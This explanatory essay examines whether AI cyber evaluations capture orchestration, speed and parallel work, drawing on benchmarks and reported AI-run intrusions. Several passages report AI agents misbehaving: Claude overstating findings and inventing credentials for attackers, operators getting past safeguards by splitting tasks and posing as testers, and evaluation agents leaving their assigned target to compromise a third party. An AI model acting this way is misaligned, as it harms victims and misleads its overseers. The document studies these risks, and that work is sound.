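# Operational tempo and multi-stage orchestration in AI cyber capability evaluations

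## What cyber evaluations are for, and the claim that they miss something

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers set up a target, such as a deliberately flawed program or a small imitation of an office network, and record how far the model gets.

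Developers use the results to help decide whether and how to release a model. Many of the leading companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties the safeguards on a model to the dangerous capabilities it shows. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how several firms handle cyber risks. They start with threat modelling, in which they work out who might misuse a model, for what purpose and how. They use this to choose which capabilities to test for, then use the test results to decide where safeguards are necessary. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests or limits on who may use the model.

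AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and works with bodies that advise businesses. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models exceeded that trend. AISI calls the set of tasks behind the estimate narrow and describes evaluations as an imperfect measure.

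### How an intrusion unfolds

A host here is any computer on a network. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and the entry *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers weaknesses in an organisation's procedures as well as in its software. The UK government's *GovAssure Cyber Lexicon* defines an exploit as code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day attack exploits a previously unknown vulnerability, according to NIST's entry *zero day attack*. Credentials are account names, passwords and other proofs of identity.

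Lateral movement means moving from one host to others on the same network. *Lateral Movement*, a reference entry by the US non-profit MITRE, notes that attackers often have to go through several systems and accounts to reach their goal, and that they may use legitimate credentials to do so, which can be harder to notice. Much of an intrusion may therefore involve no exploit.

The best-known description of the whole sequence is in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. The paper divides an intrusion into seven stages and calls the sequence a kill chain, a term from military targeting. An invented company, Marlock Pumps, can illustrate the stages. It has two hundred employees, and an attacker wants the designs for its next product, which are on a server that nobody can reach from outside.

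- Reconnaissance: the attacker studies Marlock from a distance, learning who works there and what they do.
- Weaponization: the attacker combines an exploit with a program that gives remote access, inside something an employee might open.
- Delivery: the package reaches the company.
- Exploitation: the attacker's code runs on one laptop, in the sales department.
- Installation: the remote-access program settles in, so that the attacker keeps the foothold.
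- Command and control: the laptop opens a line back to the attacker, who can now give it orders.
- Actions on objectives: the attacker goes after the designs.

At Marlock the last of these is the longest, because the sales laptop holds no designs. The attacker has to learn the layout of the internal network, find credentials that open other machines, move from host to host until they can reach the design server, then collect the files and get them out. A wrong guess can set off an alarm or lead nowhere, and then the attacker needs another route. ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour, has separate headings for discovery, credential access, lateral movement, collection and exfiltration (the theft of the data). The current version has 15 such headings and 227 techniques beneath them, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

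Hutchins and his co-authors pointed out that an attacker must get through every stage, so one successful countermeasure stops the attempt. This lesson for defenders bears directly on AI testing. They thought the security industry paid far too much attention to zero-days, because a new exploit is wasted if the attacker then reuses tools that the defenders already recognise. They also knew that determined attackers usually try again after being stopped.

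### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it has to work as an AI agent, in a loop where the model proposes an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next action. The software that runs this loop and gives the model its tools and memory is called the scaffold. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a misuse analysis from the AI developer Anthropic, describes scaffolding as the surrounding code, architecture and tooling that makes a model more capable.

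A scaffold can also make a model less capable. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) tested 13 open-source attack scaffolds and two general coding agents on the same set of security challenges. Removing the built-in knowledge base from one scaffold raised its score from 42 to 57, because mismatched reference material had been steering the agent towards wrong ideas about its target. An evaluation score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together.

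A result also depends on the token budget, which caps how many tokens a model may use in one attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. The cap matters a great deal in long tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose log-linearly with the computing power used during the attempt, with no plateau observed. Each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, models made roughly the same additional progress, so a model that fails at one budget may get much further at ten times that budget.

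### Three kinds of test

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security puzzle. Its designers hide a string of characters, called the flag, where an ordinary user cannot reach it, and the player solves the task by recovering the flag. These tasks appeal to testers mainly because they are easy to grade, since the agent either submits the right string or does not. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several public collections of CTF tasks, including Cybench and NYU CTF, as well as developers' own collections.

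An exploit benchmark tests whether a model can find a software flaw or turn a known one into a working attack. The agent typically receives a program, sometimes with a description of the flaw, and succeeds when its attack has the intended effect. This is closer to real security work than a puzzle is, because the flaws can come from software in actual use. But the task ends at the point where the attacker in the Marlock story has just got code running on the sales laptop.

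A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an agent can carry an attack from entry to goal. AISI used two in its comparison of seven models. One imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. The agent has to combine different skills over a long run of actions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes a set of tests in which the agent starts with an initial foothold and must use it to take control of more hosts.

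The borders between these are not sharp. For example, one of the five types that Peng and colleagues identify is a complete attack on a single host, which falls between a puzzle and a range. Some developers and researchers also use question-and-answer tests of security knowledge. These are cheap and useful for tracking a model's development, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that on their own they may not reflect an attacker's competence.

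### The argument in premises

The complaint about current testing concerns campaigns, meaning sustained operations against one or more organisations, made of several stages. The most direct statement of it is Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, an undated working draft from a company that builds cyber evaluations. Irregular holds that traditional benchmarks "emphasize isolated tasks" and so miss the complexity, uncertainty and dependencies of a real campaign. Irregular's remedy is a benchmark of its own, so it has an interest in the diagnosis. With speed and numbers added, the argument runs as follows:

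1. The harm a model can do depends on orchestration, operational tempo and parallelism as well as on single skills.
2. The common tests measure single skills.
3. Scores on single skills do not predict the rest well.

Conclusion: decisions based on those scores can misjudge the risk.

Orchestration means choosing, ordering and connecting the stages of a campaign, carrying information between them, and recovering from failures. Operational tempo is how fast a campaign advances in clock time, relative to how fast defenders respond. Parallelism is running several attempts, subtasks or campaigns at once.

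The support for **Premise 1** on orchestration comes from the kill chain, in which an attack fails if any link is missing, and from Anthropic's records of misuse. Guru and colleagues scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The number of different techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The account with the highest possible score belonged to the operator of an espionage campaign, also catalogued by MITRE, against about 30 organisations. That account used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher risk to the way the operator had an AI agent link the techniques together. This suggests that orchestration matters, but Anthropic designed the score, and the explanation relies heavily on one case.

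Tempo matters partly by definition. Hutchins et al. argued that defenders force an attacker to use more resources when they put countermeasures in place faster than the attacker adapts, so the attacker's speed has to be judged relative to theirs. Parallelism matters because a campaign that rarely works can still do damage if someone runs it against enough targets.

Evidence of a single bottleneck would count against Premise 1. If skilled people can already plan and run campaigns and lack only new exploits, then a model that writes exploits gives them what they need, and its ability to orchestrate adds little. Exploit benchmarks would then be measuring the right capability. Evidence that defenders stop fast or massed attacks as easily as slow, single ones would also count against the premise.

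Premise 2 is a claim about testing practice, which changes. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) surveyed the leading benchmarks and found that they still did not cover the full course of an attack or its defence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines an autonomous cyber attack narrowly, as one in which the model gets from analysing a vulnerability to a working exploit. This definition leaves out everything that happens at Marlock after the first laptop. The same paper acknowledges that it uses its CTF tasks as a proxy for discrete technical operations.

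But AISI already runs cyber ranges, and Irregular reports that its scenarios are used to test some frontier models. The premise would fail if release decisions turned out to be based on longer tests like these. It would weaken if the hardest CTF tasks required so much planning and error recovery that "single skill" poorly described what they measure.

The argument depends mostly on **Premise 3**. Two tests can look quite different and still rank models in the same order, in which case the cheaper one is good enough for many purposes. But their scores might still be only loosely related. Suppose a campaign has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, with no retries. It will finish about 3% of its campaigns. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 72%, yet a test of individual steps would show two strong agents nine points apart. Real agents can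 retry, and their errors tend to cluster, so campaign success probably depends less sharply on per-step accuracy than this example suggests.

Direct evidence is limited. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks and fail when they have to put them in sequence, but *CyScenarioBench* gives no scores. Peng and colleagues report that when a challenge required the agent to combine several vulnerabilities, only 16.67% of attempts completed the chain. That chain lay inside one self-contained challenge, however, so the result shows that combining exploits is hard but does not show how agents would perform across a network.

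The premise may be wrong if one general ability drives performance on all these tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found a strong correlation between models' general reasoning and their success at CTF tasks. If general reasoning also drives success on ranges, CTF scores will track range results quite well. Irregular's own *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* lends this some support. It leaves planning and orchestration out of its list of cyber skills because they are not unique to cybersecurity, though it grants that weakness in them often holds AI systems back. On that view, a developer could read CTF scores alongside general agent tests and lose little. Results for many models on both CTFs and ranges, at the same token budgets, would settle whether the scores track each other. Even if both tests ranked the models identically, a developer setting a capability threshold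 would still need to know which CTF score corresponds to a finished campaign.

The conclusion is only that the scores can mislead, and they could either overstate or understate risk. Irregular writes that tests of isolated tasks hide failures of integration and "therefore underestimate operational risk". This inference seems backwards, because a model that can perform every part of an attack but cannot join the parts is less dangerous than its scores on the parts suggest. An earlier critique, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), argued for looking beyond capability partly by citing attacks that researchers had studied at length but that never became practical threats.

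Evaluations can also underestimate what an attacker could do with a model if the attacker builds a better scaffold than the testers did, pays for a larger token budget, or handles the orchestration personally. Running many campaigns in parallel can have the same effect. An agent that completes 3% of its campaigns would look weak in a test of ten runs, but if it were used against a hundred companies, it would be expected to break into about three.

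Longer tests alone would not be enough to turn a score into an estimate of risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, distinguishes benchmarks, which usually show whether a model can perform a task or a sequence of tasks, from dangerous-capability evaluations, which should show how that performance changes a credible path to harm. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats the existing measures as complementary evidence and does not interpret any of them as the probability of a real incident. That probability also depends on who the attackers are and how good the defences are, which even a perfect score on a 32-step range does not measure.

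## What recorded AI-run intrusions show

Premise 1 is that the harm a model can do depends on orchestration, tempo and parallelism as well as on single skills. We can now check this against a number of real intrusions since 2025 in which AI agents did much of the work. AI could have given the attackers a skill they lacked, such as writing an exploit, or it could have let them do things they already knew how to do faster or more of them at once. CTF tasks and exploit benchmarks test for skill. If speed and parallel work explain most of what happened, these cases support Premise 1.

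### The GTG-1002 campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a single campaign. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation by a group it labelled GTG-1002 and described as Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the group got into about one target in six. The top risk score that Guru and colleagues reported appears to be based on the same campaign. If so, the two reports are not separate evidence.

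The operators had built a scaffold around Claude. A person entered a target, and the system split the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude studied several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each. It looked for vulnerabilities, then wrote and tested exploits. Once inside a network, it collected credentials, moved laterally and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It also kept notes so that the operators could resume a campaign days later without reconstructing their progress.

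People chose the targets and had to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. In one of its two timed examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was somewhere between 1% and 14%.

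At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several per second. Anthropic treats this as proof that the model was working autonomously. The rate rules out a person typing each request, but ordinary scanning software also sends requests faster than anyone could type, so the rate alone shows little about how many of the decisions the model made. It is also a poor measure of operational tempo, because a campaign can send many requests without making progress. The timings in the two examples, which are in hours, are a more useful measure of tempo.

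Claude also often overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In a long campaign, a false report of success can be worse than a failure because later steps build on it.

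### How far the doubts hold

Security researchers outside Anthropic soon questioned this account. Their most common complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other defenders can look for in their own records. The complaint is justified, and Anthropic also named no victims, so outsiders could not use the document to confirm that the campaign took place as described. Every figure above comes only from Anthropic, which could see only what passed through Claude. Anthropic has reasons to present these events favorably, since it sells the model and wants credit for catching the attackers, although it did report that its safeguards failed for a time.

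Critics also doubted the claim of 80 to 90% autonomy. Anthropic bases the estimate on tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity, but does not define a unit of work. If the unit is a request, a routine network scan counts for far more than the decision to attack the network. The figure probably means, roughly, that people were supervising and no longer carrying out most of the steps.

Another objection was that the campaign contained little that was new, since the attackers used familiar tools and failed against most of their targets. Anthropic agrees that the tools were familiar. It says they were overwhelmingly open-source and that the group's own development work went into connecting them. This weakens the case that AI gave the group a new skill, but not Premise 1, under which we would expect a campaign to be dangerous because of how its ordinary parts fit together. Anthropic does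 not compare the campaign with what a competent human team could have done using the same tools, so it remains unclear how much AI improved on such a team.

Anthropic says Claude broke the attack into parts, but it also says the surrounding software tracked the attack's state and managed the moves between phases. So some of the orchestration was in code that people had set up beforehand. A model that could not plan a campaign by itself might still carry one out inside a scaffold like this, and an evaluation that used a simpler scaffold would miss that ability.

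### Five groups that used Claude in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike the account of GTG-1002, it includes indicators of compromise for several cases, so other defenders can check parts of it. Anthropic chose notable cases and does not present them as typical, so they cannot show how common such attacks are or how often they succeed. The attackers in the cyber cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, so the cases may understate what the best models could do for an attacker.

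Five of the groups bear on speed, scale or coordination. Anthropic is the only source for the details below.

| Group | Speed | Simultaneous work | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters | From one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about 3 hours | Data from about 200 customers of a single software provider | Mostly stolen credentials |
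| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group | About 30 AI companies attacked in about 4 days | Parallel agents for reconnaissance and exploitation | One successful route, repeated with small changes |
| GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist | No timing for an individual intrusion | 42 tracked targets, at least 14 of them entered | An exploit for an undocumented flaw, which worked on at least 4 websites |
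| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Vulnerability research that continued while its owners were away | About 50 targets and five parallel lines of work | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation | Agents that rebuilt malicious software when security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted | A custom toolkit that AI helped to maintain |

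The recorded timings have no human baseline. Going from a stolen token to control of a company's cloud systems in three hours is fast, but a skilled person who found the right permissions early might also manage it. Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would previously have required teams of operators. This is the judgement of experienced investigators, but no one has tested it by giving human attackers the same starting point.

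Speed is also hard to separate from simultaneous work. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty companies in four days. If it attacked them one at a time, it spent a little over three hours on each. If it attacked ten at once, it could have spent more than thirty hours on each. The count of victims per week would be the same in both cases, but an evaluator would want to know which occurred, because a model that is slow at every task can still reach a high total by running many at once.

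The GTG-50029 case is easier to interpret. One person targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and suppliers, and broke into at least a third of them. The agents handled reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings, while the attacker used stolen access keys so that other people paid for the AI. The attacker also built a search engine for the stolen data. One person could perhaps have done any one of these things without AI, but hardly all of them within a few months. GTG-10007 worked in a similar way with more people. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents, and the group saved target lists and credentials between sessions so that it didn't have to start from scratch.

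GTG-20006 is the case most directly relevant to the race between attackers and defenders to adapt, which Hutchins and colleagues described. The group had agents monitor whether security products detected its tools and change any detected tool until the product no longer recognised it. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now get past detections faster than defenders develop them, but it adds "at least in theory" and gives no times for either side.

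GTG-10007 is the strongest evidence for new skill. The group found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in one widely used security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. The dozen or more possible zero-days in the table came from another workflow. Anthropic says attackers have historically been short of both working exploits and people skilled enough to use them, and this group used AI to get more of both. The case would count against Premise 1 if exploits alone had been the bottleneck. But as far as Anthropic describes how the group got in, its confirmed intrusions relied on weak or stolen credentials and exposed systems as well as automated exploitation, so it is hard to say how much harm the new exploits caused.

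Anthropic also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. This is compatible with the zero-days and the activist's undocumented flaw if "technique" means a kind of attack, since a newly discovered flaw can belong to a well-known type. A defender who has never seen that flaw may still recognise what the attacker does after using it. Anthropic's statement does not imply that AI contributed no new exploits.

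Attackers appear to have found ways round the false claims that troubled GTG-1002. In one of GTG-50020's workflows, the system tested each finding again for working access before adding it to the report. GTG-10007 instructed its agents to supply evidence. Checks like these suit attacks well. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a point made by Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that an exploit either works or does not, and that automated tools handle such clear signals well. If a model invents a password, it does limited damage to a campaign as long as the scaffold tries the password before going on.

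### Evidence from governments and victims

By the autumn of 2026 the evidence no longer came only from Anthropic. In July a developer released ARTEX, an open-source scaffold intended for authorised security testing, which directs AI agents to pursue a goal given in ordinary language. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, describes criminal and state-backed attackers using it against organisations in many sectors since at least August. ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to many. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that researchers examined, especially inexpensive ones from DeepSeek. Tests and safeguards at a few American laboratories therefore cover only some of the models that attackers use.

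According to the FBI, which cites another report for the figure, some of these intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. The alert also describes small groups running several intrusion campaigns at once, on a scale they could not manage before. Amazon's investigators reached a similar conclusion. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's security chief as saying that such scaffolds now run sustained operations "with minimal human intervention".

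Counts of targets need careful reading, even in official documents. One attack went through a backup service to reach its customers. In one copy of the FBI alert, the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of these customers. The text reprinted six days later by a Kansas news site, in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The weaker wording is safer to use. The difference is large because software can attempt thousands of sign-ins with little effort and fail at all of them.

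According to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), the Commission confirmed that an attack it detected on 22 October used a publicly available AI tool. It took several applications offline in response. Its spokesperson would not name the tool or estimate the scale of the attack. The Record's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* cites a Politico report that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified the tool as ARTEX. It also reports that payroll and other staff systems were disrupted for more than ten days. Investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole. The case confirms that attackers are using AI against major institutions, but it does not show what the AI added. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's decision to switch systems off.

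British reports appear to conflict on whether cyberattacks have risen. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that a comparable rise in cyberattacks had not yet appeared. He made much the same point on 3 November in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), an article on the NCSC's annual review. Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports the agency as saying that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

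The earlier articles and the November statement may both be right, because they concern different quantities. The articles compare attacks in general with the large number of newly discovered vulnerabilities, but that comparison is the reporter's own and includes no figure from the NCSC. The November statement is about attacks that use AI, which would increase if existing attackers switched to AI tools, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same. Timing probably matters too. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) shows that the annual review covers the year to 31 August, so it ends just before the rise began, when ARTEX was only weeks old.

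Some of the rise could also come from better recognition. The security company Sophos notes in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI assistance often leaves no visible trace in a victim's records, so it is probably more common than any one company can prove. ARTEX is easier to spot because it may leave its own name in the traffic it sends, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order.) A popular tool that identifies itself would make AI-assisted attacks look more common even if other kinds had been there all along. Martin's article gives no number for the rise, so it is impossible to tell how much of it comes from better recognition.

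Martin reports that the NCSC found attackers exploiting no new weaknesses, and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. The agency still saw a gain in capability. Compared with people working without AI, the AI systems were faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, and good basic security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

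### Skill, speed or simultaneous work

The best supported of the three explanations is that attackers do more work at the same time. Anthropic, the FBI and Amazon all describe small groups or single people running operations against many organisations, and their accounts cover different attackers and different models. Counting targets is also easier than establishing how much of the work a machine did. The harm depends on how many attempts succeed.

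The evidence for speed is good but less exact. The NCSC and the FBI both report it independently of Anthropic, but nobody has published timings for AI and human attackers against comparable targets. The value of speed to the attacker also depends on how quickly defenders respond. The FBI thinks these noisy attacks may well set off alarms but leave little time to organise a response. However, it also reports in its alert that security software on victims' machines automatically blocked some attempts at lateral movement.

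Apart from the newly found flaws in Anthropic's cases, there is little sign that AI supplied skills the best human attackers lacked. But those skills may have been new to the people using AI. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its cases. Such claims can be hard to assess. One of the two undergraduates in GTG-10007 had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations, so "student" may give the wrong impression. Where AI does stand in for missing expertise, single-skill tests measure something that matters. Premise 1 allows for this, since it holds only that the other factors matter too.

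The evidence on orchestration is more indirect. The FBI's December announcement offers some outside support for the conclusion Anthropic drew from its banned accounts. The FBI lists rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials among the signs of an AI-run attack. The first is a way of recovering from failure and the second carries information from one stage to the next, and both are part of orchestration. These signs show that agents do both in real attacks, but not whether the ability came from the model or the scaffold, which evaluators need to know before they can decide what to test.

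All of this evidence is probably biased towards speed and scale, because investigators are more likely to notice a campaign that sends thousands of requests or attacks thirty companies in a week. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the activity went on for so long. Someone who quietly used a model to write one exploit for one valuable target would be much less likely to appear in these reports. New skill could therefore matter more than the recorded cases suggest.

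The cases also suggest that autonomy and harm should be assessed separately. Anthropic writes that several of the most serious compromises in its September report came from operations in which a person directed every step. A developer that judged risk by autonomy alone would have ranked those operations near the bottom. Autonomy lets an attacker reach more organisations at a lower cost per attempt, but the damage to each organisation depends on other things, such as what data it holds.

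## What capture-the-flag and exploit benchmarks measure

The attackers in the recorded intrusions gained mainly from speed and from working on many targets at once. If the common tests measure only single skills (Premise 2), they would capture little of that advantage.

The table describes five tests that developers or governments have relied on. Its details come largely from AISI and from two May 2026 papers that each introduce a benchmark, Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* and Wang, Schiller and colleagues' *ExploitGym*.

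| Test | What the model starts with | What counts as success | Limit on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | One of 40 CTF tasks | The hidden string | Depends on who runs the test |
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of one of 1,507 known flaws | An input that makes the program crash | About 100 steps and $2 |
| ExploitGym | Source code, one of 898 known flaws and an input that triggers it | Running forbidden code by means of that flaw | Two hours |
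| ExploitBench | Source code, one of 41 known flaws and the patch that fixed it | Up to 16 graded steps, ending with the attacker's code running | 300 turns |
| AISI's narrow suite | A self-contained target with a security weakness | Finding and exploiting the weakness | 2.5 million tokens |

All five benchmarks end at or before the first foothold, and nobody defends the target in any of them. Only ExploitGym has a wall-clock limit, which is two hours and unrelated to how quickly a defender would respond.

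### Puzzles with a hidden answer

Cybench is now mostly of historical interest. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, so most of the rise took about a year. The figures come largely from developers' own reports, some of which used only part of the benchmark.

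Some of that rise may be due to contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or their solutions. Cybench is public, so training data may include material about its puzzles. Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since Irregular saw a similar jump in 2025 on hard puzzles that it keeps private.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports an even faster rise on CTF tasks, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Another 49-point gain would take the score past 100%, so the test was close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish between models.

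Persistence may account for part of the gain. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked its models' growing cyber capabilities to their ability to work longer on their own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model that scored 76% as the company's first trained to work across several context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once). Neither source shows how much this added to the CTF score. But if keeping track of a long investigation and dropping ideas that fail helps an agent solve hard puzzles, those puzzles already test some of what Premise 2 describes as missing.

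Unlike an attacker in a campaign, someone solving even a very hard puzzle knows that a solution exists and that the material provided is enough to find it. Marlock's attacker doesn't know whether the sales laptop will lead anywhere, and part of the skill is deciding when to abandon it.

### From a crash to a working attack

A model can pass a CyberGym task by crashing a program, which is easier than carrying out an attack. If a program on the Marlock laptop crashes, an employee restarts it, and an attacker who wants to run code there still has most of the work ahead. The best models now pass most of the tasks. Lee and Brumley give 20% as the best result in CyberGym's original paper, while Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* lists 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI built for security work. Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%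 and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, so all three were within four points of each other.

ExploitGym tests roughly the next step after CyberGym. It gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, and the model must turn that input into an attack that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. The model proves it has succeeded by recovering a hidden string that only such code could read. Another AI agent then checks the record of the attempt to see whether the model used the assigned flaw. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%).

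These figures could be too low as a guide to real attacks. Mythos Preview recovered the string 226 times and GPT-5.5 did so 210 times, but 69 and 90 of those attempts, respectively, did not count because the model had used a different flaw. An attacker would not care which flaw worked. The time limit also mattered. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept adding successes well after the second hour, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes.

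They could also be too high, because the main results come from targets with standard defences switched off. When the researchers repeated each model's solved tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120.

ExploitBench keeps the defences on from the start. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It grades 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code, through causing a crash and gaining increasing control over the program's memory, to running the attacker's own code, so the results show where each model gets stuck. Lee and Brumley tested nine models, all of which reached the flawed code on at least 38 of the 41 tasks. Under the standard conditions, Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 tasks and the other eight models on none. A pass/fail test would have given all eight a zero, although Gemini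 3.1 Pro had gained some control inside V8 on 16 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 on none.

Even the top step falls short of a usable attack. Lee and Brumley do not measure evading security software, keeping access to the target, or making an exploit reliable when the attacker is unsure which version the target runs. They warn against reading their scores as success rates in real attacks.

These tasks require many dependent steps, so "single skill" describes them poorly. When Mythos Preview completed an ExploitBench task, it typically finished between turns 110 and 200, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one action. Its successful attempts on ExploitGym took about 225 calls to the model on average. Each gain in control depended on the one before, and the agent had to recover when an approach failed. This is a kind of orchestration, but it takes place inside one program that someone has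 already identified as flawed. Premise 2 would be more accurate if it said that the common tests measure sustained work on one assigned target.

An agent can also do much during such a test that the score does not measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the "Hugging Face incident" (Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets), in which agents running ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI later built a simulated version of the test with decoy targets around its hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of these tests, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in none. An agent that leaves its assigned target and enters another organisation's systems is much closer to running a campaign than any of the 898 tasks requires, but ExploitGym's success rate does not measure this behaviour.

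### A perfect score and a set of newer flaws

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September 2026, less than four months after the benchmark appeared. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench can still rank weaker models, but it cannot show whether any later model is better than Astra.

ExploitGym has gone longer without saturating. Astra scored 42.4% on it and Sol 30.3%, both without a time limit. OpenAI says the lack of a limit made little difference because the models are fast. In November, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), a Chinese news report based on OpenAI's figures, gave 48.5% for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. It is uncertain how much higher scores can go, because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

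OpenAI suspected that contamination had affected the perfect score, so it built a version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI says that the 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

The two percentages measure different things, so they don't establish that Astra had memorised the old flaws or that 39% is its true ability. The original benchmark gives credit for partial progress, while the newer version counts only full exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench but completed a full exploit on only 20 of the 41 tasks, or 49%. If Sol resembled those models, its full-exploit rate fell from about 49% to 11.5%, which is still steep but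 much less than a fall from 78.5%.

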